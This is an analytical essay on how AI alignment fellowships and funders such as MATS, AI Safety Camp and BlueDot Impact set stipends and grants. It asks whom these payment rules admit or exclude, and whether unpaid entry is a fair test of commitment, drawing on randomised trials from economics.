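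MATS could test whether its multiplier is fair by comparing fellows who had the same composite but different kinds of experience. If those with distant experience later received higher ratings than those with direct experience, the multiplier was too low for them. With only about 120 fellows in a round, the estimate would be rough, but data from several rounds would improve it. To find out whether the multiplier also favours people with money, MATS would have to ask applicants how they supported themselves while gaining their experience.

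## What do different ways of paying participants change?

Alignment programmes and funders have tried several combinations of money, hours and place, and each lets in some people and leaves out others. Someone who can't leave home can't join a programme elsewhere even if it pays a large stipend, and a flexible remote project doesn't help someone who has no income while she works on it. No programme or funder appears to have tested how its payments affect who takes part, so the best evidence comes from experiments in other fields.

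The table compares five ways of paying participants, based on terms published by MATS, AI Safety Camp, Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* describes its smaller awards. The last two columns are inferences from those sources, because no funder publishes how many people each rule admits or excludes.

| Design | Money | Main conditions | Newly admits | Still leaves out |
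|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Full time for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London | People without savings who can move | Many carers, and people who can't leave a job |
| AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | $1,000–1,500 in total | Part time and remote; only project leads and people in low-income countries | People who need a little extra income | People with no other income |
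| Coefficient Giving career funding | Depends on the plan | Preference for people without enough other funding | People whose plans fit no programme, including degrees | People who can't wait for a decision |
| BlueDot career transition grant | $20,000–200,000 | Full time, with recent evidence of progress | People ready to leave a job | Part-timers, and people with no time to build a record |
| BlueDot rapid grant | Up to $20,000 | A worthwhile plan and a clear use for the money | People who need a few paid weeks, or a day a week | People who need longer support |

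### MATS returns to $40 an hour

In summer 2023, MATS fellows received a stipend of $40 an hour. For winter 2023–24, MATS cut the rate to $30, or $4,800 for four weeks, based on a survey of its alumni. On average, those surveyed would have accepted $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. Among the other 65%, the average minimum was about $21.79. The new rate would have been enough for 85% of those surveyed.

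MATS estimates that cutting the stipend by a quarter let it take about 18 more people that winter, in a group of 63. It had heard of only one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend. The estimate of 18 looks slightly high, since paying 63 people a quarter less frees enough money for about 16 stipends, and each extra fellow also needs housing and meals. But even ten extra places would have helped newcomers, because MATS was short of money and was turning away people it considered talented.

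There is much less evidence on whom the cut excluded. MATS acknowledges that the survey missed anyone for whom $40 an hour was already too little, because those people never became alumni, and points out that this would be true at any stipend. But it also means such a survey can only support a cut, because people who accepted $40 can say that $30 would have been enough, but not how many others would have come for $50.

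When MATS asked some of the alumni why they would have accepted so little, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. A newcomer from a poorer family is less likely to have savings or a job to return to. MATS did not report the backgrounds of the 15% for whom $30 would have been too little. If many of them had children or supported relatives, the cut may have made the group larger but less varied in background.

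MATS has since raised its stipend from $5,000 a month, for the ten-week programme that began in September 2026, to $6,400 a month for winter 2027. If a month means four weeks, the rate has gone from about $31 an hour back to $40, although $40 buys less than it did in 2023. A winter fellow will receive $19,200 over twelve weeks, compared with about $12,500 over ten weeks in the autumn.

Someone with no dependants could probably have managed on $5,000 a month, since MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. The rise matters more to people who still have bills at home. A parent who pays the median American costs for housing and childcare, about $3,000 a month in total, would have about $2,000 a month left from the autumn stipend and $3,400 from the winter one, before tax. She would still have to take her child to Berkeley or find someone to look after them for twelve weeks, and MATS does not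 list childcare among its benefits.

Higher stipends also leave less money for places. For a group of 120, about the size of the summer 2026 round, an extra $1,400 a month each costs roughly $504,000 over twelve weeks. At the autumn rate, that would pay the stipends of another 33 people. Whether the rise widens access depends partly on whether MATS would otherwise have spent the money on more places. MATS has just moved to three programmes a year, which suggests that funding limits it less than in 2023.

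A stipend can also end before the recipient finds a job. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, fellows were more likely than at the start to see funding as an obstacle to an alignment career, even though finding mentors and collaborators had become less of a problem. MATS now pays $7,680 a month during extensions of six to twelve months. Fellows who get the longest extension have almost fifteen months of income, which gives them enough time to build a publication record and apply for jobs. Those who don't get an extension go back to living on savings after twelve weeks.

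### Small stipends for part-time work

AI Safety Camp avoids most of the problems of a residential fellowship. Participants work remotely, in their own time zone, alongside a degree or a job, so they don't have to resign or move. But the camp has rarely had enough money to pay everyone who wanted a stipend.

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal, organiser Ellen explains how the camp divides the money it has. It offers project leads $1,500 and team members $1,000 if they say the money would help their work. This is a very light need test, since nobody has to prove anything. The camp pays leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else.

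For the camp's tenth edition, Ellen estimated that stipends would total at most $36,000 for leads (equivalent to 24 people), $28,000 for members in low-income countries (28 people) and $78,000 for members elsewhere (78 people). The camp had no money for the last group. It eventually spent $76,000 on stipends, somewhat more than the $64,000 Ellen had estimated for the other two groups, out of total costs of $189,000.

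Limiting stipends to people in low-income countries lets the same budget support more participants. The rule is also easy to check and doesn't require people to reveal their family's finances. But it uses a country's income as a measure of personal need, so a lawyer's son in Nairobi would qualify ahead of a cleaner's daughter in Manchester who works weekends to pay her rent and would get nothing.

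Giving stipends to project leads first has a similar drawback. AI Safety Camp requires leads of research projects to have research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or an earlier AI safety programme. The people most likely to get a stipend have therefore already completed at least one stage that they may have had to fund themselves. There is a practical case for prioritising leads, because a team can't do its project without one.

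These stipends are small even for part-time work. A lead who works the minimum of ten hours a week for fourteen weeks would earn less than $11 an hour. A team member who gave up ten hours a week of work at $15 an hour would lose $2,100 in wages and receive $1,000. The stipends can help someone who can barely cover their expenses, but they can't support someone with no other income.

Chris Leong, who received a stipend as a project lead, wrote that it "lowered my stress-level regarding finances" and made it easier to concentrate on the project. Leong was writing in support of the camp's appeal, but the account fits the Indian experiment in which workers made more plates after receiving their wages early. Tristan Williams, another former lead, gave $100 but saw "some reasonable doubt that stipends make sense", and thought paying the organisers was more important. If most participants have another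 income, they might come anyway, but the camp can't run without organisers.

Donors' money has also gone to the organisers. The appeal raised about $45,000, enough to run a smaller camp but short of the $300,000 needed to include stipends. When the organisers invited leads for the 2026 edition, they had no money for stipends. In its appeal for the following edition, AI Safety Camp asks for salaries, reserves, and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but not for stipends, even at its highest target.

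### Grants for an individual plan

People whose plans don't fit a programme can apply for a career transition grant. Coefficient Giving's grant comes closest to a need test, although the funder considers applicants' other funding rather than their wealth. It favours people who are "otherwise unable to find sufficient funding", or whose existing funding comes with serious restrictions, and may turn down a strong applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must also report other income, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant.

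The published criteria don't mention savings or family money. One of the suitable applicants they describe is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study and explore. Such a person might have large savings and no other grant. The rule sensibly stops two funders from paying for the same thing, but it doesn't direct money to people from poorer families.

These grants can support plans that a fixed programme couldn't. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft and used one to prepare for and take a master's degree in machine learning. She now works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Robi Rahman's grant supported four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree at Harvard. Bryce Cai estimates that his move would have come several months later without a grant.

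The money therefore let Cai move faster. It might make a bigger difference to someone with no savings, who otherwise couldn't move at all. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples from its successes, and it doesn't report what happened to people it turned down. It also aims to decide in about six weeks, and applicants have to support themselves in the meantime.

BlueDot Impact's larger grants don't require financial need. Applicants have to show that the money would improve their plan, for example by letting them start sooner or take on something more ambitious. They also need evidence of "concrete recent action", such as research, writing or organising, which may be harder to provide. Someone who works long shifts and then looks after a parent may have had no time for any of this. BlueDot does accept comparable achievements from other work, which should help experienced professionals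 more than people in routine jobs.

The full-time rule excludes more carers, because a parent who is free only during school hours would struggle to meet it. Grantees also can't hold even a part-time job, so a nurse couldn't keep one shift a week in case the move fails. BlueDot generally doesn't pay for master's degrees or doctorates, so Souly's plan would have needed an exception.

Grantees get regular advice and introductions as well as money. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they have to return any unspent money. That frees it for someone else, but the grantee can't use it to pay a deposit on a flat near the new job.

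Under rules it has since changed, BlueDot Impact offered small grants, mostly of £50 to £1,000, to people on its courses and reimbursed them after they had spent the money. It would not normally pay for their time, and it listed childcare with meals and drinks as a personal expense it was unlikely to fund. A parent could therefore get a refund for a conference ticket but probably not for the babysitter she needed to attend.

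BlueDot's Rapid Grants now go up to $20,000 and can cover time and living costs. BlueDot takes about five days to decide and pays each grant as a single sum, apparently before the work begins. It has made 1,359 of these grants, totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. The average may include grants made under the old rules, so newer ones could be larger.

BlueDot no longer lists childcare among the things its grants can't fund, but it doesn't say that they can cover it either. A parent could include it in her budget as a living cost, but if she is unsure whether it is allowed, she may leave it out or not apply. BlueDot could prevent that by adding one line about childcare to the page.

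Unlike the larger grants, Rapid Grants have no published requirement to work full-time. A technician on $60,000 a year who drops from five days a week to four loses $3,000 in pre-tax pay over three months, which an average grant would cover. The grants could therefore help people who can neither resign nor give up their evenings. But BlueDot says it is more likely to fund people who have taken its courses or are already active in the field, so newcomers without contacts still have a harder time getting one.

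### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

Newcomers lost one source of money in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, and in its last few years most of its work was on AI. The fund's outgoing head writes in *Closing the LTFF* that the managers want to spend their time on other work, and that other funders now make many career transition grants, unlike when the fund began.

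He also says grants to individuals are among several kinds that can be legally complex for the charity behind the fund. These complex grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he increasingly ruled out ideas to suit the charity. This may help explain why funders often prefer to pay organisations, even when an individual needs less money.

The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, concentrates on new projects and organisations. EA Funds, which runs it, argues that the field has many ways of finding and training people but far fewer ways of starting organisations to employ them. Individuals can still apply. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists researcher training as something it supports and a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000. But a newcomer who wants funding for six months of study is probably a weaker candidate than one who wants to start a project or organisation.

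The change could still help newcomers indirectly. More people are going through fellowships than the field can soon employ, and new organisations would create jobs for some of them. Those jobs would do less for people who couldn't afford the earlier stages, because those people won't be among the fellows applying.

The closure doesn't necessarily reduce the total money available. Up to three-quarters of the old fund's balance will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors choose projects together. It accepts applications from individuals and expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The rest goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which began with about $1 million.

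EA Funds intends to accept applications at any time and reply quickly, but warns that replies will be slower in the first few months. Delays are hardest on people without savings. The old fund's record is little guide to how the new one will do. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses funds for donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund because the team and scope have changed.

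### What experiments show about payment

The best experiment on need tests suggests that it matters when aid is promised. Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Certainty*, studied 1,796 high-achieving students from low-income families in Michigan, all in their last year of school. They randomly assigned the students' schools to three groups. In one group, students got a letter from the University of Michigan guaranteeing four years of free tuition if they were admitted. In another, the letter described an existing free-tuition scheme that required students to prove their family's income and confirmed the award only after admission. The remaining students got the university's usual publicity.

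Of the students with the guarantee, 63% applied, compared with 44% of those who heard about the need-tested scheme and 35% of those who got the usual publicity. The guarantee raised the enrolment rate from 17% to 26%. The letter about the need-tested scheme had no detectable effect on enrolment.

The guarantee was worth little extra money, because about nine in ten students like these would have received free tuition anyway. Paperwork doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since almost all students who enrolled filled in the financial aid forms, with or without the guarantee. Burland and colleagues think students responded to the certainty, and perhaps to the special appeal of a guaranteed price of zero. A US Education Department review in December 2025 concluded that the trial met the department's standards without reservations.

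The guarantee also changed who applied. Applicants who received it were twice as likely as the others to live in the state's remote Upper Peninsula, and they came from schools where fewer students usually applied to the university. The extra applicants it attracted were about as likely to get in as the university's applicants overall.

Among the alignment payment designs, MATS's is most like the guarantee because MATS publishes one stipend for everyone it admits. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot agree on the amount after someone applies, so people can't know before applying what they will have to live on. For 2026, AI Safety Camp mentioned a possible late grant to project leads, which was even less certain. If the Michigan result applies to newcomers, this uncertainty deters some people who would have received the money.

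Michigan could make its promise with little extra work because the state had already identified the students as poor when it gave them subsidised school meals. A fellowship has no list of poor applicants, but it could use another organisation's test. For example, it could advertise that it will pay in advance for the flight of anyone who had a need-based grant at university. Applicants would then know before they applied whether they qualified.

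The size of a payment can also change who takes part. Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (*Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research*, 2024) asked 882 randomly chosen households in Chicago to post a blood sample for a COVID-19 study, and randomly offered each household nothing, $100 or $500. Without payment, 10% of households in less poor neighbourhoods took part, compared with 2% in poorer ones. At $100 the figures were 24% and 9%, and at $500 they were 32% and 27%.

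The $100 payment therefore roughly doubled the gap between poorer areas and elsewhere in percentage points, while the $500 payment nearly closed it. In relative terms, $100 narrowed the gap, as participation in poorer areas rose from under a quarter of the rate elsewhere to over a third. But $100 hardly changed the racial mix of participants. Their neighbourhoods were on average 49% non-White with either no payment or $100, compared with 62% at $500 and 64% for all the households invited.

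Posting a blood sample takes far less time than doing a fellowship, and the study accepted everyone who posted one. Only 134 households were offered $500, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a selective programme, a higher stipend may also attract richer applicants, as Carnes and Hansen suggested about salaries in American legislatures. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that paying half a living stipend closes half the gap between a programme's participants and a representative group.

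Some obstacles take a lot of money to overcome. Cheema, Khwaja and colleagues (2026) found in *Glass Walls* that women in Pakistan were four times as likely to take up skills training if the centre was in their own village. More than half of the drop in take-up occurred as soon as women had to cross the village boundary. The researchers randomly varied stipends, which let them estimate how much money would make up for this. An earlier version, also called *Glass Walls*, puts the amount at half of a household's spending.

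Safety, not the cost of travel, explained part of the effect, and secure group transport brought more women in. A carer in Leeds stays at home for different reasons, but she too might benefit more from a part-time programme nearby than from a larger stipend in Berkeley.

Some evidence supports paying for childcare directly. N-IUSSP's *Free childcare could increase African women's economic empowerment* reports that, in a randomised trial in a poor Nairobi settlement, childcare subsidies raised mothers' employment by 17%. Mothers with free daycare also earned more without working longer hours. At least one trial elsewhere found that subsidies had no appreciable effect on mothers' work, so the effect may depend on whether suitable jobs and childcare are available. A parent who has been offered a fellowship already has suitable work.

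Higher stipends also seem to attract more applicants, though the evidence is not experimental. In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005) estimate that a 10% increase in the stipend for the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships brings 8–10% more applications. At that rate, MATS's increase from $5,000 to $6,400 a month would bring 22–28% more. The measured skill of the foundation's fellows also rose with the stipend, and there were enough good applicants to award considerably more fellowships without lowering that skill much.

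This is good news for a programme that wants stronger fellows, but it doesn't show whether they come from poorer families. If the extra applicants are mostly engineers with good salaries, a newcomer without savings faces more competition for the same places. Very small payments may not attract applicants. In *Do Financial Incentives Encourage Women to Apply for a Tech Job?*, Feld, Ip and colleagues (2023) offered some job applicants up to $10 to complete an online test, and the offer had no significant effect on women or men.

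### Has any alignment programme tested its stipend?

No alignment programme appears to have published such a test. MATS's 2023 stipend cut comes closest, but it applied to everyone at once. MATS also changed its venue, its research support and most of its mentors for that round, so even a full record of applicants' backgrounds wouldn't have isolated the effect of the stipend. The stipend rise for winter 2027 has the same weakness, because that programme is also two weeks longer than the autumn one.

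AI Safety Camp could have used its shortage of money to run a better test. If 78 team members had wanted a stipend in the tenth edition and the camp had found $39,000, it could have chosen half of them by lottery, then compared how many in each half finished their projects and how many hours they worked. A lottery is also a fair way to share money when there isn't enough for everyone. With 39 people in each half, the camp could probably have detected an increase in the completion rate from 60% to 90%, but an increase to 70% could easily have been due to chance.

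A lottery among participants would miss everyone who had already decided not to apply. To learn about them, a programme would have to vary what it promises before people apply, as the University of Michigan did. It could send an advertisement guaranteeing flights paid in advance and a fixed childcare allowance to a hundred universities chosen at random from a longer list, and send the usual advertisement to the rest. It would then compare the number of applications from each group, and ask every applicant about their parents' jobs and their own caring duties.

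## Is willingness to work unpaid a good test of commitment?

Working unpaid for months is a reasonable sign of commitment, since people who do it probably care about the work. But people who can't go without pay may care just as much, so not having worked unpaid is weak evidence about the commitment of anyone without savings. Unpaid entry does have other advantages, and replacing it would cost money.

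### The case for unpaid entry

A newcomer who volunteers on a project for ten hours a week can find out that she dislikes research before quitting a job, and her mentor can judge her ability without hiring her. Because each place costs so little, organisers can also take a chance on people no paid programme would admit. SPAR, for example, doesn't require research experience. Paying its 309 autumn 2025 mentees $40 an hour, the MATS rate, for ten hours a week over thirteen weeks would have cost about $1.6 million. If SPAR had been required to pay them and couldn't raise that money, it would have had to take fewer people, and the least experienced would probably have lost their places first.

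Even small stipends can make a program much more expensive to run. AI Safety Camp asked donors for $70,000 to run 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to run 40 with them, which works out to $2,000 per project without stipends and $7,500 with them.

Money that goes to beginners can't go to people who have already shown they can do the work. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, estimated that $1 million paid for about ten years of one person's time. The fund expected to make fewer grants to beginners and more to people with some training. An unpaid project is one way to get that training without drawing on the same budget.

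Volunteers can also start things that no funder would yet pay for. AI Safety Camp's list of later grants covers eleven projects. One of them, on policy for high-risk AI, received $594,000, while five received $10,000 or less. If nobody can pick the winners in advance, it makes sense to start many projects cheaply and see which ones work. Ariel Gil of the AI Standards Lab accepts that some projects will fail, and guesses that without the camp he would have reached a full-time job in the field at least a year later. (The camp has paid some participants in some years, so not all of this was volunteer work, and a later grant shows only that a funder liked the project.)

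Motivation also matters, more so in alignment than in most fields, because someone who learns to study AI systems can use the same skills to make them more powerful. AI Safety Camp's organisers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, and they can't tell from an application form what a person will do when a company offers three times the salary. Giving up three months of evenings is harder to fake than enthusiasm on a form. Economists call this a costly signal. It works when sending it is less of a sacrifice for people who have the quality in question, as an evening of alignment research is for someone who enjoys it.

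The trouble is that savings make the signal cheaper too.

### What unpaid work reveals

Suppose 200 people are equally committed to alignment, and half of them have savings. Three months of unpaid work is possible for 80 of the 100 people with savings and 30 of the 100 without. A programme that requires this work gets 110 people, of whom 27% lack savings, compared with 50% of the original group. It misses 90 equally committed people, 70 of whom lack savings.

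This doesn't make the test useless. Suppose the example also includes 200 uncommitted people, again half with savings, and that 20 of those with savings and 5 of those without would do the unpaid work anyway, perhaps out of curiosity or to have something to put on a CV.

| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Committed people who work unpaid | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Uncommitted people who work unpaid | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
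| Share committed among those who work unpaid | 80% | 86% |
| Share committed among those who don't | 20% | 42% |

Half of the 400 people are committed, compared with 81% of the 135 who work unpaid. The test is therefore informative, but it works very unequally for people with and without savings. A selector can reasonably conclude that someone with savings who doesn't volunteer isn't very keen. But if someone without savings doesn't volunteer, the chance that she is committed falls only from 50% to 42%, so the selector learns almost nothing. A person without savings who does volunteer deserves slightly more credit than a richer person with the same project on her CV.

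A programme with 50 places can still fill them from the 110 committed people who remain after the unpaid stage. But it also wants able people, and if ability is unrelated to savings, the unpaid stage removes about nine of the 20 most able committed people, seven of whom have no savings. The researchers it admits will therefore be somewhat weaker.

The figure of 20 uncommitted volunteers with savings may also be too low, because alignment can lead to very well-paid jobs. Someone who wants only a salary from an AI company, and whose parents can cover the rent, has a good reason to work unpaid for three months. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) remark in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, a study of health workers in Zambia, that interns typically forgo pay for the sake of their careers. Willingness to work unpaid is therefore weaker evidence of motives when it leads to better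 jobs. If 60 of the 100 uncommitted people with savings volunteered, only 57% of the volunteers with savings would be committed.

AI Safety Camp's organisers depend on volunteers, but they describe stipends as "a commitment device", meaning that people who accept money feel more bound to finish.

### Does pay attract people who care less?

Defenders of unpaid entry could still worry that a stipend would attract applicants motivated by money. Nobody seems to have tested this in alignment, but economists have tested it several times in public service recruitment, with conflicting results.

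In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 people to identify gaps in public services and get them filled in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. It randomly assigned 65 places to see the job advertised at 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 others to see it at 3,750 pesos (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). The 2,254 people who turned up took a three-hour test of ability, personality and motivation.

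The higher wage attracted people who had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job and who did better on an IQ test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about public service, by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* from J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises randomised trials. That difference would move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

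However, applicants described their own motives while trying to get a job, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of exaggeration and found none, but 76% of applicants said they had voted in the last election, whereas turnout at the 2006 presidential election was just under 59%. The researchers also didn't measure how well anyone did the job. Both wages were good by local standards, so the experiment compared two levels of decent pay and didn't test unpaid work.

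Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite in rural Uganda. BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households and sell goods such as soap and painkillers for a small profit. Earnings varied widely, so BRAC could describe the same job in different ways. Some women read that they would earn at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), others that they could earn up to 30,000, and others up to 200,000 (about $59).

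J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised earnings figure drew about three applicants per vacancy instead of two. But women who had previously volunteered in health were less likely to apply when they saw it. This may be because women took the pay as a sign of what sort of job it was. In a separate test, the high figure raised the share of women who thought the job put private gain before community health from about 40% to 47%.

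The women BRAC recruited with the low figure also did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years, those recruited with the high figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Deserranno attributes this to weaker social motivation. Disappointment may also have contributed, since many of these women must have earned far less than 200,000 shillings, and Ashraf and colleagues describe the gap as a response to an unpleasant surprise about earnings.

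The Zambian experiment tested the effect of advertising career prospects, not pay. In 2010, when the government was creating the post of community health worker, Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One read, "Want to serve your community?" The other used the phrase "boost your career" and listed the more senior jobs recruits might reach. All the recruits trained together for a year, on the same terms and with the same information about promotion, so any later difference in their work came from who had applied and who was chosen.

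Applicants who saw the career poster had better exam results. On average they seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, but that difference could be due to chance. It also appeared only among the weaker applicants, and the selection panels mostly picked strong ones. Recruits from the career-poster districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings as recruits from the other districts. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was about a quarter lower, although that result is of borderline statistical significance.

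### Why the results differ

The size of the offer is one likely reason. Mexico's higher wage was a third above the lower one, and applicants could tell roughly what the job involved from the advertisement. BRAC's highest figure was almost 29 times its lowest, for a job the women knew little about. A fellowship that advertised several times the usual stipend might put off idealists in the same way, but one that covers rent and food probably wouldn't.

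Selection also matters. BRAC's officer had only two or three applicants for each post, while the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five and chose largely on ability. Ashraf and colleagues argue that choosing the ablest applicants also brings in people who care, because they could earn more elsewhere and wouldn't apply if they didn't care. This works only if applicants know that the job does some good, selectors can recognise ability, and able people can earn more elsewhere.

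Selective alignment fellowships meet these conditions fairly well. An engineer on a good salary would gain little or no money by leaving for MATS, so someone who only wants money has little reason to apply. The last condition may fail for safety jobs at AI companies, where salaries can match the most an able engineer could earn elsewhere.

The experiment closest to unpaid entry gives more support to those who defend the practice. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *The Role of Career and Wage Incentives in Labor Productivity*, worked with a charity in Malawi that needed people to carry out a census. The charity offered some young men who had recently finished secondary school an internship with a reference and the prospect of a regular job, but no wage. It offered others a wage and bonuses, but no career prospects. About 40% of those offered the internship accepted, as did 42% of those offered the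 paid job. After training, the charity unexpectedly gave half of each group what the other group had been promised, in addition to their original offer.

This let Kim and colleagues compare men who now had identical terms but had signed up for different reasons. Those who had joined as interns without expecting pay, and then received it, worked better than those who had come for the wage. By simple division, they completed about 177 household surveys each, compared with 167 for the wage group. Interns who stayed unpaid completed only about 135.

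Eleven of the 74 interns failed the training, while none of the 74 paid recruits did, so part of the interns' advantage may come from the training having removed the weakest of them. The charity also housed everyone, and the fieldwork lasted 18 days on average. Almost anyone can afford 18 days without pay if housing is free, which may be why unpaid places were nearly as popular as paid ones. Fewer people could afford three months without pay in London.

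*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, reports that financial incentives improved public services in Sierra Leone without much harm to other motives, but that changing recruitment brought no benefit. Together with the Malawian result, this suggests that a programme should pay people even if it prefers to recruit them on other grounds.

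How a programme should announce the pay is harder to settle. After the Ugandan study, BRAC began to stress the voluntary side of the job and play down the earnings. That would be a mistake for an alignment programme, because people who can't work unpaid may not apply if they don't know there is a stipend. A programme could instead describe the work first and state the stipend plainly further down the page.

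### Paying for a short trial

Firms often make applying laborious to deter people who aren't serious. J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* describes an experiment in Addis Ababa that tested the opposite approach. Researchers randomly divided 4,689 people who had phoned about a clerical job into three groups. The employer promised one group $4.50 for completing a selection test, offered another double the $74 monthly wage, and offered the third neither.

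Without any extra offer, 41% of callers applied. The $4.50 payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points and the doubled wage raised it by 18.7 points, but the doubled wage cost 16 times as much over a single month of employment. The payment also raised the average ability of applicants, mainly by bringing in able women, unemployed people and people with little experience. *The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) concludes that applying was expensive, and more so for abler jobseekers. The expense had been keeping out the people the employer wanted. In a World Bank blog post about an early version of the study, Caria estimated that up to 30% of the callers who weren't offered the payment couldn't apply because they lacked the cash.

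The researchers measured ability, not devotion to clerical work, so their findings don't settle the worry about motives. But they suggest that a small payment at the right moment can widen an applicant pool without lowering its quality.

An alignment programme could pay applicants $200 for a day's work, such as reproducing a small result or criticising an experiment. Aleksei Khvostov, who wrote about the barriers facing mid-career newcomers, calls a paid task "both a filter and a signal", because the programme gets work it can inspect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, such a task attracted 90% of committed people and 60% of uncommitted ones, whatever their savings. It would attract 180 committed people instead of 110, and half of them would lack savings. But it would also attract 120 uncommitted people instead of 25, and the programme would have to pay out $60,000 and mark 300 pieces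 of work.

The programme could avoid most of that expense by starting with a short unpaid exercise and paying only the 40 best applicants to do the longer task. That would cost $8,000, less than half of one MATS stipend. Few people would go through two rounds of selection just for $200. Some might get a friend or an AI model to do the task for them, so the programme should also talk to applicants about what they submitted. The best remaining argument for a long unpaid project is that three months' work reveals more than a day's trial about whether someone perseveres when an experiment fails.

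Asking for existing work samples is cheaper, but it can bring back the unpaid stage, because applicants have to produce the samples in their own time. Khvostov suggests, for example, that someone with experience of running organisations could document how they improved a process for an AI safety project, which would probably mean volunteering for one first. Selection is fairer if work from ordinary jobs also counts, but many employees can't share that work and would need a set task instead. Looking at work in some form seems better than relying on CVs, as Kim and colleagues found that age, schooling and other recorded characteristics explained little of why the interns did better.

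Funders can give people who need longer to prove themselves a small grant first and a larger one later. Suppose a funder has $900,000 and one newcomer in five would turn out to be a good researcher. If it gives 30 people $30,000 each, it can expect to support six good researchers. If it gives 100 people $3,000 each for a few weeks' work and then $30,000 to the 20 who seem best, it could support up to 20. Even if half its picks were wrong, it would support ten. Someone who only wanted the money could take the first grant and do very little, but the funder would lose only $3,000.

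Making the first stage unpaid would save this funder $300,000, enough for ten more of the larger grants. If volunteers were plentiful, the funder might still find as many good researchers, though fewer would come from families without savings. The value of paying for the first stage therefore depends on how much the funder values fairness, and on whether the people an unpaid stage would exclude are better than those who would take their places.

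The funder would also need to decide on the second grant before the first $3,000 runs out, because a recipient without savings can't go six weeks without pay while she waits for a decision.
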